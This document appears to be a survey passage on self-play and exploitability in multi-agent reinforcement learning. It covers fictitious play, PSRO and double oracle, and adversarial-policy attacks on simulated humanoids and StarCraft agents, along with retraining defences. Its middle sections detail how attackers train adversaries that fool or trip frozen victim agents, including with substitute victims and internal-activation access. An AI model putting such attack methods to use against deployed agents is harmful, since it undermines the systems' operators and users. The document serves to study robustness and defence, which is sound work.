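Building the table requires many games but no training. Forty checkpoints make 780 pairings, and with 1,000 games per pairing, the sampling error in the win rate is about 1.6 percentage points for evenly matched agents. Balduzzi and colleagues made such tables for populations of 40 agents and used a matrix factorisation to plot the agents in two dimensions. Agents from a transitive game fell along a line, and those from a cyclic game formed a ring.

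### Fictitious play

In fictitious play, each player responds to the average of the opponent's past moves. The table below shows the moves of a player that begins with rock and faces a copy of itself. When two moves are equally good, the player chooses the one it did not just play.

| Round | Move | Rock, paper and scissors played so far | Exploitability of the average | Best response to the average |
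|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | 1, 0, 0 | 1.00 | Paper |
| 2 | Paper | 1, 1, 0 | 0.50 | Paper |
| 3 | Paper | 1, 2, 0 | 0.33 | Paper or scissors |
| 4 | Scissors | 1, 2, 1 | 0.25 | Scissors |
| 5 | Scissors | 1, 2, 2 | 0.20 | Scissors |
| 6 | Scissors | 1, 2, 3 | 0.17 | Scissors or rock |
| 7 | Rock | 2, 2, 3 | 0.14 | Rock |

After round 2, for example, the average is half rock and half paper. Against it, paper earns 0.5, scissors earns 0 and rock loses 0.5, so the player chooses paper again. The moves still cycle, but the exploitability of the average falls to 0.10 after ten rounds. If the player repeated its last move whenever there was a tie, the exploitability would be 0.30.

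*GARIP* (Savcı, 2026), a preprint by an independent researcher, compared fictitious play with gradient self-play on rock-paper-scissors over 5,000 steps. It measured exploitability as the sum of both players' possible gains, so the maximum is 2. Fictitious play reached 0.025, while the last policy from gradient self-play was at 1.999.

Averaging can also make ordinary self-play less exploitable. In the disc game, choosing at random among the policies from steps 0 to 31 is equivalent to playing their average position, which has an exploitability of 0.07, compared with 0.92 for the last of those policies. Balduzzi and colleagues found a similar effect in Colonel Blotto, a game in which each player divides ten coins among three areas and wins an area by placing more coins there. When they counted only the final agent, self-play did much worse than training against a uniform mixture of all earlier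 agents. It did slightly better than the mixture method when they kept every agent self-play produced.

Fictitious play takes a lot of computation in large games because, as Rudolph and colleagues note, every round requires solving a whole reinforcement learning problem. It also produces an average of past policies rather than a single network. One way to play this average is to store every past policy, pick one at random before each game and use it until the end. Merging the policies into one requires weighting each by how likely it was to reach the situation in question. For example, if one past policy always folds its first hand and another never does, only the second should influence what the merged policy does later in the hand.

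Another method, policy-space response oracles, saves past policies but chooses the mixture by finding an equilibrium among them.

### Neural fictitious self-play

Heinrich and Silver train two networks. The first uses reinforcement learning to find a best response to how the other players have been behaving. The second learns to imitate the agent's past best responses, which avoids storing every past policy.

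To learn against average play, every agent should use its average policy, but then its second network would have no best-response play to imitate. Heinrich and Silver therefore have each agent use its best response in 10% of games and its average policy in the rest. The second network learns from a memory that stores only the best-response games. When that memory is full, new entries replace old ones at random, with a probability that declines over time, so that the memory remains a uniform sample of the agent's history.

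In Leduc hold'em, the method reached an exploitability of 0.06. An exact version of fictitious play typically takes about 1,000 passes through the whole game to reach that level. A standard deep Q-learning agent remained highly exploitable because it could learn only deterministic play. Even the average of its past behaviour did not approach equilibrium. Heinrich and Silver explain that the agent's games were too similar to one another and covered too few situations.

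They also tested the method on limit Texas hold'em, but only in matches, not against a trained attacker. It lost to the top three programs of the 2014 computer poker competition by 14 to 52 thousandths of a big blind per hand.

The original neural fictitious self-play was one of the specialised methods that fell short in Rudolph and colleagues' comparison. Self-play with well-tuned policy-gradient algorithms usually did better, which is surprising because such algorithms generally cycle in games with hidden information. One likely reason is that Rudolph and colleagues gave them a larger bonus for random play than is usual in single-player problems. The bonus pulls the agent towards random play, and a pull towards a reference policy, the idea behind regularised learning, can stop a cycle. In the disc game above, adding −0.3w to the direction of each step would make the agent spiral inwards.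 Rudolph and colleagues caution that they tested only the original version of neural fictitious self-play, trained for 10 million steps, and that all the methods still seemed to be improving at that point.

### Sampling old opponents

An approach that takes less compute is to keep training one network and use its earlier versions as opponents. Bansal, Pachocki and colleagues (2017), in *Emergent Complexity via Multi-Agent Competition*, did this with simulated robots, including the humanoids of *You Shall Not Pass*. In one game, two four-legged robots raced past each other to opposite goals. When each trained against the latest version of the other, one became better early in training and the other never caught up. Training against randomly chosen old versions was more stable and, they report, produced more robust policies.

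The best range of opponents depended on the robot. In a sumo game, sampling opponents from the whole history worked best for the four-legged robots, and sampling from the newer half worked best for the humanoids. *Efficient Competitive Self-Play Policy Optimization* (2020) found less difference between ways of choosing opponents. In another simulated sumo game, agents trained on the latest, the best or random past opponents won between 49% and 51% of their games against one another. In Gomoku, a board game, the most lopsided pairing was about 57 to 43. But these matches were between finished agents and did not test how exploitable each agent was.

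Training against old opponents helps most with forgetting. In the dodging example, mixing the two attackers would let the network learn weights that work against both. Sampling old opponents also discourages an agent from following a cycle, because opponents from earlier in the cycle keep returning. However, the deployed policy is still the latest network, not an average of past policies. Bansal and colleagues reason that an agent trained this way should be able to beat random older versions of itself, but this may be impossible in a strongly cyclic game.

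Uniform sampling also wastes many games on opponents that are far too weak to teach the agent anything, as *Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* points out. A strategy that appears in only one of 1,000 checkpoints will come up in one game in 1,000. Prioritised sampling instead chooses opponents according to the agent's win rate against them.

An agent that trains against past opponents cannot encounter a strategy that none of them played. In the two-digit game, every stored opponent writes 00, so play can stay at a local equilibrium however the agent samples them. Training against random past opponents also did not prepare the humanoid runner for the blocker that lies on the ground.

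### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Savcı's preprint gives some of the most direct recent evidence on deep self-play. It tests policies from four board games, trained with eight random seeds, by freezing each one and training a new opponent against it. The table shows the new opponent's win rate, so a lower figure means the frozen policy was harder to beat.

| Game | Against the latest opponent | Against an average opponent | With a pull towards the agent's running average, against an average opponent |
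|---|---|---|---|
| Connect Four | 79% | 86% | 43% |
| Othello | 94% | 86% | 55% |
| Animal Shogi | 25% | 58% | 43% |
| Hex | 93% | 96% | 92% |

In Animal Shogi, a small chess-like game, the fresh opponent's win rate against ordinary self-play fell from 52% to 28% during training. In Connect Four and Othello it fell only slightly, which Savcı attributes to cycling. But a local equilibrium or a weak learner could also produce a flat curve, and Savcı attributes the Hex result to a weak learner. Pulling the agent towards its past policies improved results, which supports the cycling explanation but doesn't prove it. Training against an average opponent, the remedy closest to fictitious play, clearly helped only in Othello and made results much worse in Animal Shogi.

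All four games have perfect information, so exact best responses would not cycle forever. Heinrich and Silver note that in any finite two-player zero-sum game with perfect information, repeatedly computing a best response to the latest policy reaches an equilibrium. The first round gets the last moves of every possible game right, the next corrects the moves before them, and so on back to the opening. This works only if each response is correct in every position, including positions neither player currently reaches. Self-play with a neural network does not guarantee this, so any cycling in Connect Four would have to come from imperfect learning.

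Developers now also use self-play to train language models. *Stratagem* (2026) builds on a 2025 method called SPIRAL, in which two copies of the current model play text-based zero-sum games and learn from wins, losses and draws. The opponent is always the latest version of the model, as in the disc game, where this kind of self-play goes in circles.

There is little evidence that language models cycle in this way. *R-Diverse* (2026) studies a related setup in which one model writes questions and another learns to answer them. It identifies a problem called cross-iteration mode cycling, in which the questions within each batch are varied but old types return in later rounds. This may be repetition in the training data rather than a cycle of strategies that beat one another, because the two models have different jobs and are not rivals in a symmetric game.

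## Simulated humanoids: fine-tuning against a discovered adversary

The simplest way to fix the humanoid runner in *You Shall Not Pass* is to train it a little longer against the prone blocker that beat it. Gleave and colleagues tried this in their 2019 study, published in 2020, and then attacked the retrained runner again.

### Four games and eleven victims

The study used four games that Bansal and colleagues had built in MuJoCo, a physics simulator common in robotics research. Each robot senses the positions, velocities and contact forces of its own joints, and the positions of its opponent's joints. The victims were agents that Bansal's group had trained in pairs by self-play for 680 million to 1,360 million timesteps and then released publicly.

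Gleave and colleagues trained each adversary with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a standard algorithm that limits how far one update can change the policy. The adversary received a reward only at the end of an episode, positive for a win and negative for a loss or a draw. Training took about eight hours on four processor cores. They used five random seeds per victim and kept the best adversary.

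| Game | How a player wins | Victims | Adversary's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| *You Shall Not Pass* | The runner crosses a line, or the blocker stops it | 1 runner | Won 86%, against 47% for a normal blocker |
| *Kick and Defend* | The kicker scores a penalty, or the goalkeeper prevents it | 3 kickers | Won more often than normal goalkeepers against most victims |
| *Sumo Humans* | A humanoid stays standing after its opponent falls | 3 wrestlers | Won 88%, 62% and 45% |
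| *Sumo Ants* | The same, with four-legged robots | 4 wrestlers | Won much less often than in *Sumo Humans* |

The adversary in *Kick and Defend* never stands up either. In the sumo game, a wrestler that lies down loses at once, so the adversary learned to kneel in the centre of the ring. In 88% of games, one victim fell over while trying to tackle it. The other two victims resisted better, and the adversary did worse against them than normal opponents did.

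The four-legged victims resisted best. Gleave and colleagues suggest that this is because the adversary controlled fewer of the victim's inputs and so had fewer ways to confuse it. The position of an ant's joints is described by 15 numbers, compared with 24 for a humanoid's. But a robot on four legs is probably also harder to topple, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the inputs.

The lifeless blocker almost never won, so unfamiliar behaviour alone does not explain the runner's defeats. A blocker that moved at random did no better, and both kinds of opponent also won less than 1% of games in sumo. The evidence is weaker in *Kick and Defend*, where they won between 30% and 50% of games, because a goalkeeper that does nothing still wins whenever the kicker misses.

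### Single and dual fine-tuning

Gleave and colleagues fine-tuned the runner in two ways. Single fine-tuning trains it against the adversary only. Dual fine-tuning trains it against either the adversary or a normal blocker, chosen at random at the start of each episode. Both use the same training procedure as the attack. The table gives the share of games each blocker won.

| Blocker | Original runner | After single fine-tuning | After dual fine-tuning |
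|---|---|---|---|
| Known adversary | 87% | About 10% | About 10% |
| Normal blocker | 48% | The runner forgot how to play it | 57% |
| Fresh adversary | – | At least as high as the first adversary's rate | At least as high as the first adversary's rate |

(The study gives both 86% and 87% for the first adversary, and both 47% and 48% for the normal blocker.)

Single fine-tuning caused severe forgetting. Dual fine-tuning largely avoided it, but the runner still lost to the normal blocker more often than it had before fine-tuning. Gleave and colleagues suspect that the original runner relied on cues that help against normal opponents but that an adversary can easily manipulate. If so, a runner that learns to ignore those cues loses some of its skill against normal opponents. A runner that could not see its opponent lost 78% of games to the normal blocker.

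Whether dual fine-tuning is worthwhile depends on how often the adversary turns up. The repair saves the runner about 77 games in every 100 against the known adversary and costs it 9 in every 100 against the normal blocker. If a fraction *q* of opponents use the known adversary, the runner comes out ahead when

77*q* > 9(1 − *q*),

which means when *q* is above about 10%. Against an attacker who trains a fresh adversary, the runner gains nothing to offset the loss.

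The new adversaries won by lying on the ground and tripping the runner, whereas the first adversary had made it fall without touching it.

### Did the runner become more robust?

Gleave and colleagues see this change as partial progress. In their view, fine-tuning protected the runner against attacks that work by confusing it, so the new adversaries had to interfere with it physically. They acknowledge that adversarial policies seem hard to eliminate, but consider larger-scale versions of the defence promising.

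However, the fresh adversaries also beat the original runner, so it may have been vulnerable to tripping from the start, and the first attack may just have found a different weakness. In that case, fine-tuning could have removed one of many weaknesses. It is also possible that the fresh adversaries found tripping by chance and that confusing the runner would still work.

Researchers could settle this by training many adversaries, from different seeds, against both the original and the repaired runner, and counting how many win without contact. They could also penalise contact during the adversary's training, which would force it to look for confusing postures. If such adversaries beat the original runner but consistently fail against the repaired one, the repair protects against at least the confusing postures that this kind of training can find.

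Another check would be to hide a new adversary from the repaired runner. The original runner won 99% of games against the first adversary when it could not see its opponent. If the repaired runner also recovers when it can't see the new adversary, that adversary still depends on what the runner sees, regardless of how the contact looks on video.

Even a confirmed improvement would cover only one runner in one game after one round. Further rounds would show whether each new adversary takes longer to train. Each round takes 20 million timesteps for the attack and 20 million for the fine-tuning, so 17 to 34 rounds would take as many timesteps as the victims' original self-play. Gleave and colleagues propose a broader version of the defence, which would keep adding new agents to a population of opponents and train each agent against a fixed opponent for a long time to avoid local equilibria.

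### Stronger attacks in 2021

A defence that withstands an adversary trained with PPO may still fail against a stronger one. In *Adversarial Policy Training against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) used recordings of the victim's play to train one network to imitate the victim and another to predict how the game state changes. A method for explaining neural networks then estimates how much the victim's action at each step depends on what it observes of the adversary. The adversary earns extra reward for changing the victim's actions, and the reward is larger when this dependence is stronger.

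On the MuJoCo games, this attack won an average of 60% of games, compared with 50% for the original attack. It reached a 50% win rate after 11 million training steps instead of 20 million. Wu and colleagues also retrained victims against the adversary. The retrained victims beat it but lost to ordinary agents, as the runner did after single fine-tuning.

Guo, Wu and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Policy Learning in Two-player Competitive Games*, changed the attacker's goal. Many competitive games are not exactly zero-sum, because designers add rewards for good posture or penalise both players for a draw. An attacker that maximises only its own reward may then pass up chances to hurt the victim. Guo and colleagues instead maximise

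V_adversary(s) − V_victim(s),

the difference between the two players' expected future rewards from state *s*. The attacker learns both quantities from its own observations, though it needs to know the victim's rewards during training. In a true zero-sum game, V_victim equals −V_adversary, so the difference is just twice the adversary's own value and the new goal is equivalent to the old one.

The reward rules that Guo and colleagues list show how the goals can differ.

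| Outcome for the attacker | Attacker's reward | Victim's reward | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blocker stops the runner and stays standing | 1,000 | −1,000 | 2,000 |
| Blocker stops the runner but falls | 0 | −1,000 | 1,000 |
| Runner gets through | −1,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |
| Sumo win | 1,000 | −1,000 | 2,000 |
| Sumo draw | −1,000 | −1,000 | 0 |
| Sumo loss | −1,000 | 1,000 | −2,000 |

A sumo attacker trained to maximise the difference between its own reward and its opponent's has a reason to prefer a draw to a loss, while one that counts only its own reward does not. In *Sumo Ants*, the attacker trained on the difference learned to throw itself out of the ring before touching its opponent, which counts as a draw, and it avoided defeat in about 88% of games. This exploits a loophole in the rules more than a flaw in the victim. Gleave and colleagues had changed the sumo rules so that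 a player who falls untouched no longer gets a draw, and the trick would presumably fail under their version.

Averaged over six runs, the new attack's win rate was higher than the original attack's by 24 percentage points in *You Shall Not Pass*, 15 in *Sumo Humans* and 8 in *Kick and Defend*. In a small version of StarCraft II, a strategy game in which players build armies, the new attack won 98% of games, compared with 31% for the original. It took about 1.4 times as long to train.

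Guo and colleagues address the objection that this comparison is unfair to the original attack. That attack was meant to make the victim fail, so outside zero-sum games it should arguably minimise the victim's reward instead of maximising the attacker's. They tested an attacker that only minimised the victim's reward. In the sumo games it reduced the victim's wins about as much as their own method did, but in StarCraft II it almost never won or drew. Players there start in opposite corners of the map, and an attacker has to build its own army before it can interfere with the victim's.

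Two further experiments suggest that neither keeping the victim secret nor adding a little randomness to its play offers much protection. In the first, Guo and colleagues trained adversaries against agents that won only 18% of their games against the real victims. Those adversaries then beat the real victims in 77% of games in *You Shall Not Pass* and 70% in *Kick and Defend*, so an attacker can train against a weaker substitute. In the second, the victim chose one of two self-play policies at random for each game, and the attack still worked.

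Adversaries need less training when they have access to the victim's network. In *Red Teaming with Mind Reading*, Casper, Killian and colleagues (2022) trained adversaries against 20 agents in a simulated football game. Adversaries with access to the victim's internal activations did as well after 5 million timesteps as black-box adversaries did after 50 million. Developers always have this access to their own agents, so they could use it to reduce the training needed to test them against fresh adversaries.

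### Retraining against the stronger adversary

Guo and colleagues also retrained their victims, using equal numbers of adversarial and normal episodes, much like dual fine-tuning. They tested each retrained victim against their own adversary and one from the original attack. The table gives the percentage of games the victim won or drew.

| Game | Original victim against new adversary | Retrained on new adversary, against new / original | Retrained on original adversary, against new / original |
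|---|---|---|---|
| *You Shall Not Pass* | 30 | 93 / 94 | 86 / 91 |
| *Kick and Defend* | 26 | 68 / 66 | 35 / 73 |
| *Sumo Humans* | 63 | 90 / 82 | 71 / 80 |
| *Sumo Ants* | 97 | 98 / 91 | 91 / 93 |
| StarCraft II | 2 | 89 / 99 | 4 / 87 |

Retraining on the stronger adversary also protected victims against the weaker one, but retraining on the weaker one often failed to protect them against the stronger. In StarCraft II, a victim retrained on the original type of adversary avoided defeat in 87% of games against that type but in only 4% against the new type. In *You Shall Not Pass*, the protection carried over in both directions, perhaps because the two adversaries behave similarly there. Guo and colleagues recommend retraining against the strongest adversary available.

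The retrained victims kept their ordinary skill better than the dual fine-tuned runner had. Against a regular opponent, the retrained runner's win rate went from 60% to 59%, and one retrained humanoid wrestler's went from 75% to 81%. With 100 games per test, the sampling error is four or five percentage points, so both changes could be due to chance.

The best share of adversarial episodes in training varied by game. Guo and colleagues raised it from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points. Larger shares generally made the victim more robust but worse against regular opponents. In *You Shall Not Pass* and *Kick and Defend*, even a 10% share helped against the adversary. No share made a difference in *Sumo Ants*, which fits the loophole explanation, since a victim can do little about an opponent that jumps out of the ring.

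Every adversary in the table was trained against the original victim, so these results don't show how the retrained victim would fare against a fresh adversary, the test that the 2019 defence failed. The 93% in *You Shall Not Pass* therefore corresponds to the runner's roughly 90% against the known adversary in Gleave and colleagues' experiment, where a fresh adversary then won at least as often as the first. The StarCraft II result shows how narrow the protection can be even without a fresh adversary. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2023) later turned to defences with formal guarantees in *PATROL*.

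### Attacks and retraining in 2025 and 2026

Attacks on humanoids have continued to improve. Jiang, Tian and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Disruption in Reinforcement Learning*, used the language model GPT-4o to write the adversary's reward function. In each round, the model generated four reward functions, and an adversary trained briefly on each. A second copy of the model picked the best one, and the results guided the next round. The search needed four rounds and 32 calls to the model.

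The method then looks for critical moments, when a mistake would harm the victim most. In *You Shall Not Pass*, forcing the victim to act at random at those moments raised its failure rate from 52% to 79%, while doing so at the same number of randomly chosen moments raised it only to 57%. The adversary then trains further, with an extra reward for changing the victim's actions at the critical moments while barely changing what the victim observes.

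| Game | Attack of Gleave and colleagues | Attack of Guo and colleagues | Attack of Jiang and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| *You Shall Not Pass* | 51% | 74% | 85% |
| *Kick and Defend* | 68% | 80% | 91% |
| *Sumo Humans* | 37% | 51% | 65% |

All these figures come from Jiang and colleagues' own runs. The original attack's 51% in *You Shall Not Pass* is far below the 86% that Gleave and colleagues reported, and Guo and colleagues' rerun also reached about half. One likely reason is that Gleave and colleagues kept the best of five adversaries, whereas Guo and colleagues averaged over their runs. The newest attack's 85% only matches the best early result, so part of the apparent progress since 2019 may be greater reliability. The comparison covers only attacks on fixed victims, so it does not show how well retraining would work against the new method.

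An attacker may not need to take part in the victim's contest. Peng, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Neutral Agent-based Adversarial Policy Learning against Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained bystanders that neither fight nor help anyone but can get in the way. These bystanders cut the victims' win rates by 87% to 96% on four StarCraft II maps, and by 80% and 40% in two driving scenarios. Peng and colleagues report that existing defences failed to stop the attack in a few experiments.

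*Keep on Going* (2025) trains a humanoid's movement controller to withstand an attack policy that is trained alongside it. The attack policy's goal is the attacker's value minus the controller's, the same form that Guo and colleagues use. The paper argues that an attacker trained on a purely zero-sum goal may stop improving, so the controller overfits to weak attacks. The controller can then look more robust in training than it is.

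Forgetting can also return when rounds of attack and retraining alternate. *Adversarial Sensor Errors for Safe and Robust Wind Turbine Fleet Control* (2026) used such rounds to train wind farm controllers against attackers that corrupt their sensor readings. The training problem is similar to the one in games, although these attackers are not game opponents. The controller from the ninth round had effectively lost the ability to run the turbines without an attacker.

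## Laser Tag and other small games: training against populations

The humanoid runner learned to beat the adversary it trained against, then lost to the next one. A natural remedy is to keep every opponent found so far and train against all of them, but that still requires deciding how often to use each opponent and which new ones to add. The double oracle method, which McMahan, Gordon and Blum published in 2003, calculates both, and later researchers adapted it to neural networks.

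### Double oracle

Each player has a population, which is a list of strategies that starts short and grows. The method repeats four steps:

1. Fill in a payoff table for every strategy in one player's population against every strategy in the other's.
2. Solve the table for an equilibrium, which gives each player a mixture over its own population.
3. Find each player's best response to the other's mixture, searching every strategy in the full game. (The "oracle" is whatever supplies this answer.)
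4. Add the best responses to the populations and return to step 1, or stop if neither improves on the current mixture.

The table below shows the method on rock-paper-scissors when both players start with rock alone.

| Round | Population | Equilibrium mixture | Exploitability | Best response added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Rock | Always rock | 1 | Paper |
| 2 | Rock, paper | Always paper | 1 | Scissors |
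| 3 | Rock, paper, scissors | One third each | 0 | None |

In round 2, each player has only rock and paper, and always plays paper because it beats rock and draws with itself. In round 3, no move earns more than zero against the mixture, so the method stops. Because step 3 searches the full game, the final mixtures are an equilibrium of the full game as well as of the table. Fictitious play still had an exploitability of 0.33 after three rounds. But double oracle made no progress until its last round, and it needed every move in the game.

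The method saves work when an equilibrium uses a small share of available strategies. In *A Unified Game-Theoretic Approach to Multiagent Reinforcement Learning*, Lanctot, Zambaldi and colleagues (2017) cite evidence that this share shrinks in many games as they get longer. They give rock-paper-scissors as an example of the worst case, since its only equilibrium uses all three moves.

Researchers in evolutionary computing arrived at a similar idea by another route. *Policy Space Response Oracles*, a 2024 survey by Bighashdel, Wang and colleagues, describes how populations that evolved against each other went in cycles and lost traits that later turned out to be useful. To prevent this, researchers kept an archive of strategies. One such archive, Nash memory (2003), stores the strategies that make up an equilibrium among all those found so far.

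### Replacing the oracle with reinforcement learning

Large games have too many strategies to search for a best response, so Lanctot and colleagues train one, using a method they call policy-space response oracles (PSRO). Each strategy is now a policy, usually a neural network, and the population begins with a single policy that acts at random. They estimate the payoff table from simulated games. In each training episode, the new policy faces an opponent drawn from the current mixture.

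These opponents do not learn while the new policy trains, so the policy faces the same single-agent problem as an attacker with a frozen victim. Each round of PSRO therefore trains an adversary against the current mixture and adds it to the population. The finished agent is also a mixture and draws one policy for each game.

Other rules for choosing the mixture turn PSRO into other methods. Putting all the weight on the newest opponent gives repeated best responses. Equal weights give fictitious play, and equilibrium weights give double oracle.

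When opponents are sampled by their equilibrium weights, a policy with zero weight never appears, so the new policy gets no practice in situations that only the missing opponents would create. Lanctot and colleagues guarantee each of *m* policies a share of at least γ/*m*. With γ = 0.4 and ten policies, every opponent appears in at least 4% of games. Their preferred rule, projected replicator dynamics, enforces this minimum while raising the share of policies that score above the mixture's average and lowering the share of the rest.

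A learned best response can also be weaker than the true one, so a round that finds no improvement does not prove that the mixture is an equilibrium. Bighashdel and colleagues mention a more cautious term, "resource-bounded Nash equilibrium", for a mixture when the search finds no improvement with the available resources.

Training each policy from scratch is slow because each has to relearn the basic skills of the game. Lanctot and colleagues developed a parallel version, deep cognitive hierarchies, which fixes the number of levels in advance and trains them all at once. Level 0 acts at random, and each higher level trains against a mixture of policies up to its own level. The parallel processes exchange copies of their policies only periodically, so the opponents are slightly out of date.

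### Laser Tag with agents from another run

In Laser Tag, two agents move around a grid and fire beams of light at each other. Each sees 17 squares ahead, 10 to either side and 2 behind. An agent hit twice returns to a starting position, and the agent that hit it scores a point. In this version agents lose no points for being hit, so the game is not zero-sum.

Lanctot and colleagues trained pairs of agents with ordinary reinforcement learning, in which each agent treats the other as part of its environment. They repeated the training with different random seeds and then paired agents from different runs. On the smallest map, agents that had trained together scored 30.44 points between them per game, and agents from different runs scored 20.03, a loss of

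(30.44 − 20.03) / 30.44 = 34.2%.

The table compares these agents with ten-level hierarchies. "Together" is a pair's total score when both members come from the same run, and "apart" is the total when they come from different runs.

| Map | Ordinary training: together / apart | Loss | Hierarchy: together / apart | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small2 | 30.4 / 20.0 | 34.2% | 28.2 / 26.6 | 5.5% |
| Small3 | 23.1 / 9.1 | 62.5% | 27.0 / 23.5 | 8.2% |
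| Small4 | 20.2 / 5.7 | 71.7% | 18.7 / 15.9 | 15.0% |

The runs differed only in their random seeds, so the ordinary agents had overfitted to their training partners. The loss grew as the maps became larger and the players could see a smaller share of them. It was under 3% in two other grid games, about gathering apples and reaching destinations, where the agents had little need to respond to each other.

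Most of the benefit came from the first few levels. On Small4, the loss fell to 24.6% with three levels, 15.6% with five and 15.0% with ten. The agent also kept much of the benefit when it used only its top-level policy instead of the full mixture. Its losses on the three maps were then 14.7%, 27.0% and 11.8%, worse than the mixture on the first two and slightly better on the third.

These losses do not measure exploitability, because they are based on the pair's total number of tags, so a 20–0 game counts the same as a 10–10 draw. The strangers also had not trained to exploit anyone. The experiment shows that ordinary multi-agent training can produce agents that cope badly with unfamiliar behaviour, and that training against a population reduces the problem.

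### Exploitability in Leduc hold'em

In Leduc hold'em, a six-card poker game, Lanctot and colleagues could measure exploitability directly. PSRO and the parallel hierarchy both reduced it faster than neural fictitious self-play at first, but then levelled off and ended up more exploitable. Adding levels to the hierarchy reduced its exploitability, but by smaller and smaller amounts.

Lanctot and colleagues attribute the plateau to how the methods mix strategies. Neural fictitious self-play learns separate action probabilities for each situation, while PSRO chooses a whole policy before the hand begins. In a population of ten, only two or three policies might ever reach a particular decision late in a hand, so the mixture has little freedom to produce the right probabilities there, and bluffing depends on those probabilities.

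PSRO and the hierarchy did better against fixed opponents, which included a random player and players from an equilibrium-finding algorithm stopped after 500 iterations. Their policies had trained specifically to exploit flaws in other policies. Setting the minimum-share parameter γ to 0.4 gave the lowest exploitability, while 0.1 gave the highest winnings against the fixed opponents.

### Why exploitability can rise between rounds

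Double oracle ends at an equilibrium, but its mixture can get worse before it reaches one. *Anytime PSRO for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (McAleer, Wang and colleagues, 2022) illustrates this with a game of three strategies. The payoffs below reproduce the paper's results, with the strategies labelled A, B and C.

| | Against A | Against B | Against C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| B | +1 | 0 | −2 |
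| C | 0 | +2 | 0 |

Both players start with A alone. The best response is B, which wins 1, so the exploitability is 1. Now each population holds A and B. Since B beats A, the equilibrium of this small table is always to play B. But C beats B by 2, so the exploitability has doubled. One round later the method adds C, which never loses, and the exploitability drops to zero. (McAleer and colleagues add up both players' figures, so they report a rise from 2 to 4.)

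If C beat B by 100 instead of 2, the exploitability would rise from 1 to 100 before it fell. In a large game, developers stop PSRO long before it converges, so they may stop while exploitability is high.

The rise happens because the table contains only opponents already in the population. Anytime double oracle still restricts each player to its own population, but lets the opponent use any strategy in the full game. With A and B available, the safest mixture is A two thirds of the time and B one third. It loses an average of 2/3 against either B or C, so its exploitability is 2/3, down from 1.

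Exploitability can never rise under this rule. Giving a new strategy zero weight recovers the old mixture, so the best available mixture is at least as good as before.

Finding the worst opponent in the full game is hard, which is also why exploitability is hard to measure. Anytime PSRO, the learned version, trains one opponent continuously against the mixture while the mixture shifts towards policies that do better against that opponent. The trained opponent then joins the population. McAleer and colleagues report that exploitability tends not to rise in practice, but this is no longer guaranteed, because a weak opponent makes a mixture look safer than it is. *Self-Play PSRO* (2022) adds a second new policy in each round, trained against both the other side's newest policy and its mixture.

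Bighashdel and colleagues report an objection to the reasoning behind the anytime method. A population's least exploitable mixture never becomes more exploitable as the population grows, however the population was built. A developer could therefore run ordinary PSRO and look for the safest mixture at the end. A mixture that is safe to deploy may not be a good one to train the next policy against. Comparisons between methods should also score every population by the same rule, because otherwise the quality of the policies can't be separated from the quality of the weights assigned to them.

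### Games with many decisions

A strategy in double oracle is a complete plan for every possible situation, and the number of plans grows exponentially with the number of situations. *XDO* (2021) gives a small example. The first player picks one of two rock-paper-scissors games and a move in it. The second player learns which game was picked and then moves. The second player has six individual choices, three in each game, but nine complete plans. PSRO had to add all nine plans in 122 of 150 trials with exact best responses. With ten such games, there would be 30 individual choices and 59,049 plans.

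XDO applies double oracle to individual decisions. Its smaller game contains every action that a past best response used in a given situation, and a player can mix those actions separately in each one. The number of rounds grows at most in proportion to the number of information states, though Bighashdel and colleagues note that each round implicitly needs more simulation. They also cite a 2024 proof by Zhang and Sandholm that ordinary double oracle can take exponentially many rounds in games of this kind.

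Pipeline PSRO, from 2020, aims to shorten each round. As Bighashdel and colleagues describe it, several policies train in parallel at different levels, each against an equilibrium mixture of the levels below, so a policy has already started training when its turn comes to join the population. The method achieved state-of-the-art results in Barrage Stratego, a version of the board game with fewer pieces. The league that trained agents for StarCraft II also drew on the PSRO framework.

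Some methods adjust the mixture continuously instead of solving a new table each round. When a policy joins, the usual procedure resets every policy to equal weight, which discards what the method had learned about the older ones. *Virtual Double Oracle* (Wang, Aristi Reina and Papadaki, 2026) instead gives the new policy the weight it would have had if it had been present from the start. The method can calculate this weight from the new policy's payoff against the opponent's average past play, without replaying any games. If two older policies have weights 2 and 1 and the new one gets 3, the new one is played half the time and the older two keep their two-to-one ratio.

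With *k* policies and *T* rounds, their bound on exploitability scales as √(*k*/*T*) instead of √(*k* ln *k*/*T*). At *k* = 100, this improves the bound by a factor of about two. The bound covers only opponents already in the population, and it assumes that the disruption from adding policies grows no faster than their number. In experiments on matrix games, poker and the card game Goofspiel, a version that discounts the reconstructed history could substantially reduce exploitability with a suitable discount.

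### Choosing which policy to add

A best response to the current mixture may be nearly the same as a policy already in the population, so many variants of PSRO reward new policies for being different. Bighashdel and colleagues distinguish behavioural diversity, where policies visit different situations or act differently in them, from response diversity, where they produce different payoffs against the same opponents. In 2019, Balduzzi and colleagues proposed an early method for response diversity that trains each new policy only against equilibrium opponents that the learner already beats or draws with. Yao and colleagues objected in 2023 that existing diversity measures had no clear connection to exploitability. Their own method rewards a new policy for widening the range of behaviour that mixtures of the population can produce.

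*Global Policy-Space Response Oracles for Two-Player Zero-Sum Games* (Zhang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) presents Global PSRO, a method that looks for the policy that will most improve the population. It draws many mixtures at random and trains a single network to respond to each. Each response is a candidate, and the method estimates how exploitable the population's best mixture would be with that candidate included. It then adds the candidate with the lowest estimate to the population, along with the opponent used to attack it in that estimate.

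They also prove a limit on ordinary PSRO. For any rule that chooses the training mixture from the current payoff table alone, and any number *N*, there is a symmetric zero-sum game with *N* strategies in which PSRO with that rule either never reaches an equilibrium or has to add every strategy first. Some of these games have an equilibrium made of one strategy, which a better rule would reach within three additions. The better rule needs payoffs from outside the table, which nobody has in a large game. Global PSRO uses trial attacks to estimate them.

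The table below comes from their experiments with 13-card Goofspiel, in which players bid cards to win prizes. It gives the estimated exploitability of each population's best mixture after equal numbers of game steps, averaged over four runs.

| Method | 19.2 million steps | 76.8 million | 153.6 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| PSRO, equilibrium weights | 0.579 | 0.284 | 0.193 |
| PSRO, equal weights | 0.500 | 0.277 | 0.230 |
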